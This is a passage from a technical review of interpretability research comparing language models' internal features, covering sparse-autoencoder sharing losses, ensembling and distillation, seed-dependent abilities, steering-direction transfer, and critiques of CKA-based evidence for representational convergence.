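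For Qwen3, the variance lost through sharing does three times as much damage per unit as the variance its dedicated SAE misses. For Gemma 3, it does less than a fifth as much. Some of these figures depend on differences of one or two units in the last printed decimal, so the ratios for OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 are very uncertain. The Qwen3 result is firmer because KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions move from the original ones, gives a similar ratio. It rises from 0.186 with the dedicated SAE to 0.309 with SharedSAE, so each unit of variance lost through sharing again does about three times as much damage as the dedicated SAE's own errors. Wu and Che's atlas also did much more damage to a Qwen model than to Mistral when they left each of them out of the panel, though extreme activations may explain that.

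It is therefore partly luck that 0.21 and 0.22 are so close. The estimate also has little to do with strength, because the four models are all base models of similar size. Some of what SharedSAE misses is probably due to fitting one dictionary to four models, not to features that only one model has. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable latents did little damage compared with removing stable ones, but this result has a similar limitation because they compared SAE seeds, not different models.

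### What an average can hide

Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that their scores give little weight to rare tokens. Suppose an ability is needed at one token in 10,000, and losing it raises the cross-entropy there by 5, which makes the correct token about 150 times less probable. The average cross-entropy rises by only 0.0005. If replacing all activations with their average raises the average cross-entropy by 7.6, then losing the ability lowers cross-entropy recovered by 0.00007, too little to show in a table with three decimals.

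The feature behind this ability would hardly affect explained variance either. If it accounts for 2% of the variance at the tokens where it is active, it accounts for 0.0002% of the total, and its disproportion is about 33. A model could have many such features without visibly changing the averages above.

A better test would use text on which the stronger model does better, and would measure how much of its margin survives:

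$$\frac{L_{\text{weak}} - L_{\text{shared}}}{L_{\text{weak}} - L_{\text{strong}}}.$$

Here $L_{\text{weak}}$ and $L_{\text{strong}}$ are the two models' losses, and $L_{\text{shared}}$ is the stronger model's loss when it runs only on the part of its activations that the weaker model shares. A result of 1 would mean that the stronger model keeps its full advantage over the weaker model without its unshared features, and 0 would mean that it loses all of that advantage.

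Existing tools are too crude for this on ordinary text. In Chen and colleagues' stitching experiment, mapping Gemma 2 9B's activations into the 2B model's space and back raised the 9B model's loss by 0.30, almost twice its 0.16 lead over the 2B model. The formula would give about −0.9, which mostly reflects errors in the map. Measuring the margin this way requires either a much better map or tasks on which the two models' performance differs much more.

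### What models with different seeds add to one another

Ensembling is a more indirect way to measure how much the unshared features contribute. Researchers train several models separately and average their predictions. If all the models had learned the same things equally well, the average would be no better than any one of them.

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of using unlimited computing power to train on 200 million tokens of web text, repeated many times. They could make a single model ever larger, or train more and more models of 300 million parameters, differing only in seed, and average their logits, the scores that a model turns into next-token probabilities. Extrapolating from the models they trained, they estimated that the loss would approach 3.43 for the single model and 3.34 for the ensemble. An ensemble of three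 models already had a loss below 3.43. With training settings chosen for ensembles, the ensemble's estimated limit fell to 3.27. The members can't be too small, because ensembles of models with 150 million parameters did not beat the single model's limit.

Kim and colleagues then compressed an ensemble of eight models into one by training a new 300-million-parameter student on text the eight had jointly generated, mixed with the original data. The best ordinary model of that size had a loss of 3.57, the ensemble 3.32 and the student 3.36, so the student kept 83% of the ensemble's gain. Most of what the eight models learned between them fits into one model, so a single model lacks it because of how its training went rather than because it is too small.

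The gain extended to harder tasks. Kim and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text and averaged them. Mean accuracy on three mathematics tests rose from 35.8% for one model to 40.6% for eight. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, accuracy rose from 44% to 53%. The copies all started from the same pretrained weights, so they probably diverged less than models trained separately from scratch.

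Another of their results makes the interpretation harder. A student trained on text from a single 300-million-parameter teacher, again mixed with the original data, reached a loss of about 3.43. This student achieved more than half of the ensemble's gain over an ordinary model without a second seed.

### Several views of the same thing

Kim and colleagues cite the multi-view theory to explain the advantage of ensembles. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) developed the theory for image classifiers in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*. It starts from the observation that many things have several features that are each enough to recognise them. For example, a network can identify a car from its wheels, windows or headlights.

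In a simplified case, a network has to tell cars from cats. Of the car images, 80% show both wheels and headlights, 10% show only wheels and 10% show only headlights. The network's random starting weights determine which of the two features it learns to detect first. If it learns wheels first, it classifies 90% of the car images correctly, and these images stop having much effect on its weights. The remaining 10% are too few for it to learn to detect headlights, so it memorises them individually. It ends up with perfect accuracy on the training images but only 90% on new ones.

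A network with a different seed may learn headlights instead. An ensemble with both kinds of network can recognise all the cars. If each view is equally likely, the chance that $K$ networks all learn the same view is $2^{1-K}$, which is 50% for two networks and 0.2% for ten.

The theory also explains why a single student can learn the features that the ensemble detects. Some cars have headlights that look a little like a cat's eyes. A network that identifies cats by their ears gives such an image no cat score, but an ensemble in which some members detect eyes gives it a small one. A student trained to reproduce these small scores must learn to detect both ears and eyes, which the correct labels alone would not require.

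This example is a problem for the argument at the start, because the data don't lead both networks to the same features. The wheel network and the headlight network have no car feature in common, yet both recognise the 80% of car images that show wheels and headlights. Each recognises a further 10% that the other misses, for a total of 90%. All of the wheel network's ability to recognise cars comes from an unshared feature, but it recognises no more of the images than the headlight network does. The unshared part can therefore carry all of a model's ability at a task without making that model better at it than another.

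Real image classifiers seem to have such spare views. Allen-Zhu and Li trained new networks on the output of an intermediate layer of one network, giving each new network only an eighth of the channels. For one design, a single network's accuracy on a 100-class test fell from 79.1% to 76.9%, while an ensemble's accuracy fell only from 82.6% to 82.2%. Language is redundant too, but it may not offer equally good alternative views of everything a model needs to learn.

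### Different views or less noise?

Averaging would also help if the models had learned the same features and differed only in random errors. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, work out this explanation for simplified models. For an ensemble of $E$ models, the expected squared error is

$$C_{\text{cross}} + \frac{C_{\text{self}} - C_{\text{cross}}}{E}.$$

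Here $C_{\text{self}}$ is the expected squared error of one model, and $C_{\text{cross}}$ is the expected product of two models' errors on the same input. Averaging $E$ models leaves their shared errors in place and shrinks the rest in proportion to $1/E$. In the case analysed, the unshared errors keep growing as training reuses the same data, so averaging helps more.

Language models behaved as this account predicts. When Yang and colleagues trained on a fixed set of web text, the loss on new text reached its minimum after roughly 9 to 14 passes through the data and then rose. Averaging several models reduced the rise. With the same computation, averaging four models gave a loss 0.16 lower than training one model of twice the width. The theory explains this without assuming that the models learn different views, because its simplified models have fixed random features and training only adjusts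 the weights that combine them.

*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024) shows that an infinite ensemble of random-feature models, each with more features than training examples, is equivalent to one infinitely wide model, so the ensemble has no capability that a larger model would lack. Earlier experiments on image classifiers suggested something similar for trained networks. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022), larger single networks reproduced the robustness of ensembles, and the ensemble members disagreed most on the images where extra capacity would help most. Kim and colleagues' ensembles are an exception because they beat the estimated limit for a single model of any size.

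A fall in loss can't settle the question, because disagreement lowers the loss of an ensemble whatever its cause. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, set out the relation. Averaging the logits of $S$ models gives each token $y$ a probability proportional to the geometric mean of the models' probabilities $q_s(y)$. In a given context, the ensemble's loss is lower than the members' average loss by exactly

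$$-\log \sum_y \Big(\prod_s q_s(y)\Big)^{1/S},$$

regardless of which token comes next. This quantity is zero if the models agree and positive otherwise, because a geometric mean is never larger than an ordinary mean. For example, suppose there are two possible tokens, one model gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the other gives them 10% and 90%. The ensemble gives 50% to each and has a loss 0.51 below the members' average. It has gained no knowledge of which token is right, and has merely stopped being confidently wrong.

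Higher accuracy is somewhat better evidence of different knowledge, but a majority vote among models with unrelated errors also raises accuracy. The most useful evidence comes from distillation, the training of a student on an ensemble's outputs. Allen-Zhu and Li compared trained networks with models whose features stay fixed at their random starting values, which are close relatives of the models in Yang and colleagues' theory:

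| Image classifiers | Single model | Ensemble of ten | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed random features | 76.7% | 80.4% | 77.3% |
| Trained features | 95.2% | 96.3% | 96.2% |

The student kept 16% of the gain in the first case and about 85% in the second. This is what one would expect if ensembles of trained networks gain from having learned different features, because a model with fixed features can't acquire another model's features. Kim and colleagues' 83% resembles the second case. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that the networks in their ensembles were almost equally accurate, so the gain does not come from compensating for a few failed runs. Averaging rarely helped when they used artificial data drawn from normal distributions, which had no alternative views to learn.

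Even the benefit from a single teacher may fit the theory, since Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that the student learns the teacher's view from its outputs and finds another by itself. But cleaner training targets would also help a student under the noise account, so both mechanisms probably contribute. An ensemble's gain therefore doesn't measure the value of its members' unshared features, because noise inflates the gain and a useful feature that only one member of eight has may barely affect the average.

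### Does this apply when data are plentiful?

Companies train large models on trillions of tokens rather than repeating a few hundred million many times. Kim and colleagues tested up to 1.6 billion tokens and expect the data savings to persist beyond that, but this is a long extrapolation. If ensembling mainly removes errors caused by overusing scarce data, combining ordinary models trained with different seeds should help little.

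Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that the gain persists in more ordinary models. They studied public families of models that differ only in seed, and small models of their own that predict single characters. In the small models, the gain changed little above 25 bytes of training text per parameter. It decreased slowly with model size. For the DataDecide family, trained on the C4 web corpus, the gain was proportional to $N^{-0.162}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters, and the avoidable error that remained after ensembling was proportional to $N^{-0.240}$.

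For a model ten times larger, the gain therefore falls by 31% but the remaining avoidable error falls by 42%, so disagreement between seeds makes up a growing share of that error. The exact share is uncertain because it depends on an estimate of how unpredictable text itself is. The gain was also larger on specialised material, such as chess games, chemical formulas and computer-checked proofs, than on web text. This matters for the argument about capability because specialised material is where one would look for a strong model's advantage.

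### Rare tasks and larger models

Comparing models of different sizes is a better test of how much capability the unshared features carry than comparing models of equal strength. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) ask what a larger model learns that a smaller one never would, even with unlimited training data. They begin with a simple network that learns several tasks at once and has room for a fixed number of features. They prove that the best such network keeps the features with the highest utility, defined as how often a feature's task occurs multiplied by how important the feature is to that task.

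Suppose, for example, that one task makes up 95% of the data and another makes up 5%, and that the features within each task have importance 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The common task's features then have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.059 and 0.038, and the rare task's best feature has a utility of 0.05. A network with room for four features learns only the common task's features, while one with room for five also learns the rare task's best feature.

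Each feature in this set-up supplies an equal part of the activation variance, so removing the larger network's fifth feature removes 20% of the variance. Doing so lowers performance over both tasks by only 3.6%, a disproportion of 0.18, but removes all performance on the rare task, a disproportion of 5. The argument at the start holds here because the larger network's whole margin comes from its unshared feature. But that feature has the lowest utility of the five, so its average effect will necessarily look small.

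A real network must also retain what it learns about a rare task until the next example arrives. Huang and colleagues found that narrow networks repeatedly learned from a batch with rare examples and then lost that progress when updates from the common tasks reversed it. Wider networks had already learned the common tasks so well that these produced only weak updates, which left the progress on the rare task intact.

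To test this in language models, Huang and colleagues trained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with two artificial tasks. In one, the model had to learn a hidden order among 100 arbitrary tokens and say which of two came first. The other was modular addition. Examples appeared at rates from about a thousand per batch to one every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the rarer versions, and they also did well on pairs they had never seen, so they had not just memorised the examples. At the same frequency, the features needed for the task, such as a direction that ordered the 100 tokens, were more clearly present in the larger models.

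The learning and forgetting cycle appeared here too. When Huang and colleagues inserted 100 examples every 100 batches instead of one per batch, the models learned the task less well, although the total number of examples was the same. Updates from ordinary text often pointed along the direction that mattered for the task in a model with 20 million parameters, but were almost perpendicular to it in a model with a billion parameters.

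This is the best evidence that part of a larger model's advantage comes from new features. However, the tasks were artificial, and Huang and colleagues warn that they did not test the largest models or those trained for unusually long. They also stress that smaller models can represent these tasks, and suggest that making examples more frequent might help as much as making the model larger. The new features are unshared only relative to smaller models. Another equally large model trained on the same data would probably learn them too, and including it in the comparison would then remove them from the unshared part.

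### Equal averages, different abilities

Models of equal size can also differ in ways that an average does not show. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to predict whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the random seed. Accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8% on ordinary test sentences, but from 0% to 66.2% on pairs that swap the subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first does not imply the second.

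The runs seem to have arrived at different solutions, not just better and worse versions of the same one. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the successful models used sentence structure, while the others mostly relied on which words the sentences had in common. Earlier researchers had examined the models' weights and shown that the two groups also lay in separate regions of low loss.

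Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found similar splits in newer models. They replaced the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B with random weights and retrained the model from 80 seeds on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. With 10% MMLU data, the models formed two groups. One scored near 0% because it never learned to answer in the right format, and the other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. The groups remained distinct when Zhao and colleagues measured loss instead of accuracy. By contrast, the distribution of loss on the training text had a single smooth peak. When they repeated the experiment with the 1.5-billion-parameter version, all the models learned the format.

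In a second experiment, larger models differed more from one another in their behaviour. Zhao and colleagues trained small Transformers on artificial English in which statements become questions, such as "My unicorn does move" and "Does my unicorn move?" The training questions fitted two rules, one based on grammatical structure and one based on word order. On new sentences where the two rules gave different answers, three-layer models scored around 70% and followed neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they consistently followed the wrong rule.

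Chance also affects when an ability appears. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined ten seeds of Pythia at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. One test required the model to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. This ability appeared suddenly, at a different point in training for each seed, and never appeared in some of the smaller models. Every model with 160 million or 410 million parameters had it by the end of training. One small model could therefore have an ability that another lacks, but the difference would disappear in larger models.

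These experiments show that two models can have nearly the same average loss even when one has abilities the other lacks. None of the researchers compared the models' dictionaries, so the experiments don't establish whether those abilities depend on unshared features.

### Old features put to better use

Baherwani and colleagues traced the sudden appearance of an ability to a change in the model's attention patterns, which determine how strongly each attention head draws on each earlier token. They took the last saved version of a model that could not yet do a task and the first one that could. They then ran the earlier version with the later version's attention patterns in up to 16 heads. This recovered most of the difference between the two versions in the probability of the correct answer.

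Everything else, including the directions that the heads read from and write to, came from the earlier version. That version already had nearly everything the task required, and mainly lacked the ability to fetch information from the right place. In such a case, a comparison of dictionaries might show no new latents, only familiar ones active at new positions in the text. However, the two versions came from the same training run and were at most 1,000 steps apart, so separately trained models may differ in more than their attention patterns.

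There is also evidence that a model can gain ability through directions it shares with a weaker one. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) transferred mathematical reasoning between models without training either of them. Post-training turns a base model, which only continues text, into one that follows instructions and solves problems reliably. The researchers ran the base and post-trained versions of Qwen3-4B on the same questions and averaged the difference between their activations. They then converted this difference into a direction in the base version of Qwen3-14B, using a linear map fitted with only the main directions of the two base models' activations. They added that direction to the 14B model's activations at every layer while it wrote its answers.

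The 14B base model's accuracy on AGIEval Math rose from 61.1% to 71.3%, above the post-trained 14B model's 67.8%. The average gain over four mathematics tests was 6.4 points. The post-trained 14B model is a weak point of comparison, since it also scored below the post-trained 4B model, which reached 75.6%. But the gain over the base model is considerable, and it came from a map that can carry only a limited number of directions common to both models. The 14B model evidently had much of the ability already, and the added direction helped it use that ability more reliably.

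Balasubramanian and colleagues also conclude that the method can only bring out abilities the model already has. They found that the altered models began their answers in fewer ways, which suggests that the direction concentrates the model's output on approaches that tend to work.

Experiments with Gemma 2 illustrate that limit. The direction came from the difference between asking a model to reason step by step and asking only for the answer. The 2B model's direction raised the 9B model's accuracy on GSM8K from 3% to 60%, but the 9B model's direction raised the 2B model's accuracy only from 6% to 10%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning had a similarly unequal effect, bringing the 9B model to 67% and the 2B model to 13%.

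The 9B model therefore has something that the 2B model lacks and that neither a prompt nor a transferred direction can provide. It could be a set of new features, more precise versions of the features both models share, or better ways of combining features. Researchers could investigate this by training probes on both models to detect the intermediate results of each problem. If the 2B model's activations contain the intermediate results but its answers are wrong, the 9B model's advantage lies in how it combines them.

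## Whether models agree more where they succeed

If models succeed because they have learned the same features, their activations should be most alike on the problems they solve. Their activations should vary more on the problems they fail, since there are many ways to get a problem wrong. Researchers can test this by grouping problems according to how many models solve them and comparing whole activation spaces on each group, which doesn't require matching any latents.

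### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

This prediction draws on *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that networks trained on different data, with different objectives and even on different kinds of input, are converging on one statistical model of reality. The same world produces both images and text, so a model that learns enough from either should end up representing that world. The paper also argues that the more tasks a model must do well, the fewer representations will work, so more general models have less room to differ and strong models should be alike.

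Their main evidence is the overlap between nearest neighbours. For each input, they found the $k$ other inputs with the most similar activations in one model, did the same in a second model, and calculated the fraction of neighbours the two lists shared. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more benchmark tasks overlapped more with one another. Better language models also overlapped more with vision models when the vision models were given Wikipedia images and the language models were given the captions.

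The hypothesis is about strong models in general. It makes a prediction about particular problems only if we assume that models which solve a problem have represented it correctly and models which fail have not. But a model could represent a problem well and still make a mistake in working out the answer.

### Centred kernel alignment

Most tests of the hypothesis on language models use centred kernel alignment, or CKA. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) proposed it for comparing networks because earlier measures often failed to match up the layers of two networks trained from different seeds. Let $X$ hold one model's activations, with one row per problem and the average subtracted from each column, and let $Y$ hold the other model's. The tables $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$ then give the dot product between every two problems in each model. Linear CKA is the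 cosine similarity between the two tables:

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\lVert K \rVert_F\, \lVert L \rVert_F} = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F\, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}.$$

The similarity score is 1 if the two models arrange the problems identically, up to an overall scale. Rotating a model's activations doesn't affect the score, so the comparison needs no stitch between the models, and they can differ in width. Stretching some directions more than others changes the score. The directions with the most variance dominate it, so a rare feature hardly affects it.

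### Sixteen models and 800 problems

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, ran the test on 14 instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and added two models with 70 and 72 billion as a check. They used 200 problems each from GSM8K (mathematics), ARC-Challenge (science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and HellaSwag (commonsense), and recorded each model's activations at the last token of the prompt, before it wrote anything. They called a problem hard if at most 4 of the 14 models solved it and easy if at least 10 did, and averaged the similarity over all 91 pairs of models.

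| Comparison | Measure | Hard problems | Easy problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects | CKA | 0.897 | 0.830 |
| All subjects | Neighbour overlap | 0.645 | 0.584 |
| Mathematics only | CKA | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Extended to 70–72 billion parameters | CKA | 0.901 | 0.839 |
| Four base models | CKA | 0.962 | 0.827 |

For the base models, "hard" means that none of the four solved the problem and "easy" means that all four did.

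Contrary to the prediction, the models were more alike overall on the problems they failed. The prediction held only for mathematics. Usama and Chang also found that similarity was 0.875 in the layers before the model's "decision" and 0.274 in the layers after it. In a third experiment, they trained a probe to predict from one model's activations whether that model would answer correctly. The probe also worked on other models, with 66% accuracy, but removing what it had detected changed few answers. They conclude that language models share a way of reading problems but not a way of reasoning about them.

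### Too few problems, too many dimensions

CKA can be high for activations that have nothing in common. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for two matrices of unrelated random numbers. If both have $N$ rows and $P$ columns, it simplifies to

$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{P}{P + N + 1}.$$

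The diagonals of the two tables cause this. In a space with many dimensions, random vectors are nearly perpendicular, so each has a large dot product only with itself. Both tables then have large numbers on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, which makes them similar. With 2,048 dimensions, the formula gives 0.91 for the 201 hard problems and 0.72 for all 800. Real activations are less affected because most of their variance lies in far fewer directions.

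The study's numbers fit this pattern. The average CKA between trained models was 0.612 on all 800 problems but between 0.83 and 0.90 on groups of about 200, although the two results may also come from different layers. A score of 0.897 therefore doesn't show that the models are nearly identical on hard problems.

However, the bias doesn't readily explain the difference between hard and easy problems. The two groups are similar in size (201 and 224), and for random numbers the formula gives a gap of only 0.01, compared with the observed 0.067. For the base models, the easy group was smaller (100 problems against 173), so the bias should have raised its score, but it scored much lower than the hard group. Neighbour overlap also shows more agreement on hard problems, and chance alone would give only about 2% overlap in either group.

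The bias could still matter if hard problems spread the activations over more directions than easy ones do. A version of CKA that removes the effect of the diagonal would settle this. Usama and Chang rely on centring the activations instead, but ordinary CKA already includes centring and is still biased.

The mix of subjects is a more serious problem. Within single subjects, CKA was higher on hard problems by 0.110 in science, 0.084 in TruthfulQA and 0.007 in commonsense, but lower by 0.122 in mathematics. These differences average only 0.02, less than a third of the overall gap. The rest could arise because the hard and easy groups contain different mixes of subjects. Any model will separate arithmetic from everyday stories, and this shared contrast raises CKA in a group that contains plenty of both. The single-subject comparisons avoid this problem, but they use much smaller groups, where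 the bias is strongest.

### Why hard problems might look alike

Usama and Chang suggest that models spread their attention more evenly over the text of hard problems, which blurs the differences between models. In six models, the entropy of the attention weights, a measure of how evenly they are spread, correlated with difficulty at 0.41 to 0.48. But longer prompts allow higher entropy. Attention spread evenly over 50 tokens has an entropy of 3.9, compared with 5.3 for 200 tokens. If hard problems tend to be longer, the correlation could reflect length alone.

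They suggest that the exception arises because mathematics allows few correct methods, so models that succeed must work alike. This is doubtful, because small networks learn different circuits for modular addition. The measurement also can't test the explanation, because it is taken at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written any of its working.

Usama and Chang's comparison with untrained models suggests a simpler explanation. Models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained models, and their neighbour overlap was also higher (0.592 compared with 0.435). Usama and Chang infer that models start out similar because of their architecture and that training drives them apart. But Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, had already found the same reversal in image models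 and traced it to the inputs. Similar images stay similar after passing through the early layers of almost any network, even a random one. Two random networks scored 0.99, while a pretrained network and a fine-tuned copy scored 0.95. When they subtracted the part of each similarity table that could be predicted from the similarity of the raw images, the random pair dropped to 0.43 and the trained pair only to 0.72.

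Language models with random weights would also give similar activations to prompts that share many words. A useful control would therefore be to measure CKA between random models separately on hard and easy problems. If random models also agreed more on the hard ones, the problems' wording, rather than reasoning, would explain the result. Usama and Chang report the random baseline only for all 800 problems together.

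High similarity between models does not imply that they succeed at a task. *Cross-Architecture CKA Reveals Where Sequence Models Converge and Diverge* supports this independently. It compared small Transformers with two kinds of recurrent network on five artificial tasks and found moderate CKA between architectures even when all of them performed near chance. There is weaker evidence that models agree more where they fail. This may be true for science questions and common misconceptions, but it is not true for mathematics.

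### Before and after the "decision"

The drop from 0.875 to 0.274 does not establish that models read problems similarly but reason about them differently, because the dividing line has little to do with a decision. Usama and Chang place it at the first layer where a probe can predict better than chance whether the model will answer correctly. A probe could do this as soon as the activations show that a problem is hard, long before the model has settled on an answer.

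The low figure is also hard to reconcile with the CKA of 0.917 that the study reports elsewhere for deep layers. The discrepancy may arise because the dividing line falls at different depths in different models, so the later stages may pair layers with different functions. Some drop near the output would be unsurprising anyway, because the last layers prepare a prediction over each model's own vocabulary.

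Both stages are also measured at the last prompt token, so the comparison doesn't cover the text in which a model works through a problem. Measuring generated text can change the score considerably, as Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) found in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*. They had Qwen3-14B describe scenes from captions and used the corrected CKA to compare its activations with those of a vision model shown the matching images. The score was 0.410 when they averaged over the generated tokens and 0.184 when they used the prompt. No single generated token scored as high as the average. The models in Usama and Chang's study might therefore be more alike or less alike once they start writing.

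### What a correctness probe detects

The transferred probes' 66% accuracy is only about three percentage points higher than the 62.9% they would get by always guessing each model's more common outcome, whether right or wrong. The study also doesn't describe any map between the models, so it is unclear how a probe trained on one can be applied to another with a different width and coordinate system.

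The small gain may come from problem difficulty, since a probe that detects difficulty would transfer to any model that struggles with the same problems. Models clearly encode some information about their chances of success before they answer. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on trivia questions in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and the probes predicted success on other sets of factual questions before the models began to answer. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) trained linear probes for difficulty in 60 model variants. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), probes predicted how hard people find a problem better than they predicted a model's own success rate, and their predictions of the success rate got worse as the model reasoned for longer.

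This would also explain why removing it changes so little, since knowing that a problem is hard doesn't supply the answer. The removal experiment also has other weaknesses as evidence. The reported 1.5% of changed answers comes from the five problems that all 14 models solved, and is about one answer in 70 if every model was tested on all five. On problems that at least 10 models solved, 5.5% of answers changed. The experiment removes only the one direction that a linear probe uses for a yes-or-no question, and later layers may recover the information from other directions. Usama and Chang call the shared information "epiphenomenal", meaning that it accompanies the answer without helping to cause it. Their experiment shows this at most for that one direction, which may not hold the models' shared knowledge.

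### Is the convergence real?

In 2026, several groups also questioned the original evidence for convergence, most of which compares vision models with language models. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that larger models get higher scores by chance. They are wider, which inflates CKA, and deeper, which gives researchers more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. To correct for both, they shuffled which caption went with which image, repeated the whole search for the best layers, and took a high percentile $c$ of the resulting scores. The calibrated score is

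$$\max\left(\frac{s - c}{1 - c},\, 0\right),$$

where $s$ is the score with the true pairing.

After this correction, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between neighbour overlap and ability stayed near 0.85. The paper therefore proposes an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which models converge on which inputs are close to each other but not on the overall arrangement of inputs.

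Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that models agree closely even on neighbours. The original test used only 1,024 image–caption pairs, so an input's ten nearest neighbours were often only loosely related to it. When they searched among 15 million pairs, the overlap between an image model's neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The overlap stayed stable when they increased the number of neighbours with the size of the collection, so the two kinds of model agree on broad categories but not on finer distinctions.

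Two papers disagree about what these measures show. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the contrast between local and global agreement is misleading, because neighbour overlap ignores exact distances and CKA depends on them. It compares minimum spanning trees, which connect all the inputs using the shortest total length of links. Stronger models agreed more on these links too, but much less on their lengths. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) replies that about 88% of the links two models share join an input to its nearest neighbour, so the trees mostly repeat the local result.

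Shi and colleagues also found that the calibration can remove a real trend. With shuffled captions, the highest score can come from a layer where chance scores are high, even if the true best match is at a different layer. In the LLaMA-1 family, calibration changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead of the best ones, the calibrated trend kept its original direction. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

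Language models that read the same text agree closely with one another. Koepke and colleagues compared how six of them ranked the distances between captions of the same kind of object, and found correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. They also found that, among language models stronger than those in the original study, better scores on reasoning benchmarks no longer came with closer agreement with a vision model. The vision model may limit how far agreement can rise, but the result is also consistent with recent gains in reasoning coming from something that such measures don't detect.

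### The same features put to different uses

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) shows in a simple case that networks can have similar activations without similar abilities, and vice versa. Its network multiplies an input by one matrix, $W_1$, to get its activations, and multiplies those by another, $W_2$, to get its output. Multiplying the activations by an invertible matrix doesn't change the output if $W_2$ absorbs the inverse, as in Elhage and colleagues' thought experiment about word embeddings. If the invertible matrix does more than rotate and rescale the activations, CKA between the original and transformed networks can fall even though the two networks give identical outputs. Changing only $W_2$ can change the outputs but not the activations, so CKA stays at exactly 1.

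Braun and colleagues also found that robustness to noise in the weights forced networks that compute the same function to have similar activations, while good generalisation and robustness to noisy inputs did not. So when separately trained models have similar activations, the cause may be a pressure other than the need to get answers right.

Language models provide an example of the second case. Reasoning models often backtrack, abandoning a line of thought to try another. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of this behavior in a version of Llama 3.1 8B that DeepSeek had fine-tuned for reasoning. They ran the base and fine-tuned models on the same reasoning texts and computed a direction in each from its activations shortly before the text backtracked. The two directions had a cosine similarity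 of about 0.74. Adding the base model's direction to the reasoning model made it backtrack more, but adding either direction to the base model had no such effect. The base model therefore already has the direction but doesn't use it to backtrack.

One of these models descends from the other, so they are more alike than separately trained models would be. *What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) compared two separately trained models, Qwen and DeepSeek, on computer code. The models largely agreed on which programming concepts get their own circuits, with a rank correlation of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust, but Qwen handled those concepts 12 to 13 layers later than DeepSeek. Similarly, the four models that share one dictionary in Ognev and colleagues' work agreed much better on what a latent responds to than on how it steers the output.

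Counting shared features will miss this kind of difference between two models. The backtracking direction would count as shared at a threshold of 0.7, although only one of the models backtracks when researchers strengthen it. Comparing the feature's effects in each model, as in the causal tests described earlier, could reveal the difference.

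## Unshared features, human concepts and supervision

People may understand a feature that only one model has and fail to understand one that every model has. Whether a feature counts as shared depends on which models researchers compare. To name a feature, someone must write a description that correctly predicts when it will be active, and some people can do this when others can't. A radiologist, for example, could name features of an X-ray that most people couldn't, and a feature that nobody can name today may get a name later.

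### Four combinations

| | People can name it | People can't name it |
|---|---|---|
| **Other models have it** | The neuron that responds when the previous token is a comma | A few widely shared dimensions in vision models; no clear example in language models |
| **Other models lack it** | Qwen3-8B's latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Many dimensions in vision models; only unconfirmed candidates in language models |

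Qwen's political latent is the best example of an unshared feature that is easy to label. Jiralerspong and Bricken checked the label by strengthening the latent while asking Qwen about controversies in other countries. Qwen still brought up the "Communist Party", so the latent doesn't represent propaganda in general. Llama's latent for American exceptionalism passed a similar test. Claude had described that latent more broadly, as responding to claims about nations, particularly the United States, so steering led to a more precise label. The evidence for the label of Qwen's latent is stronger than the evidence that the feature is exclusive to Qwen, since nobody has shown that Llama's activations lack the same information.

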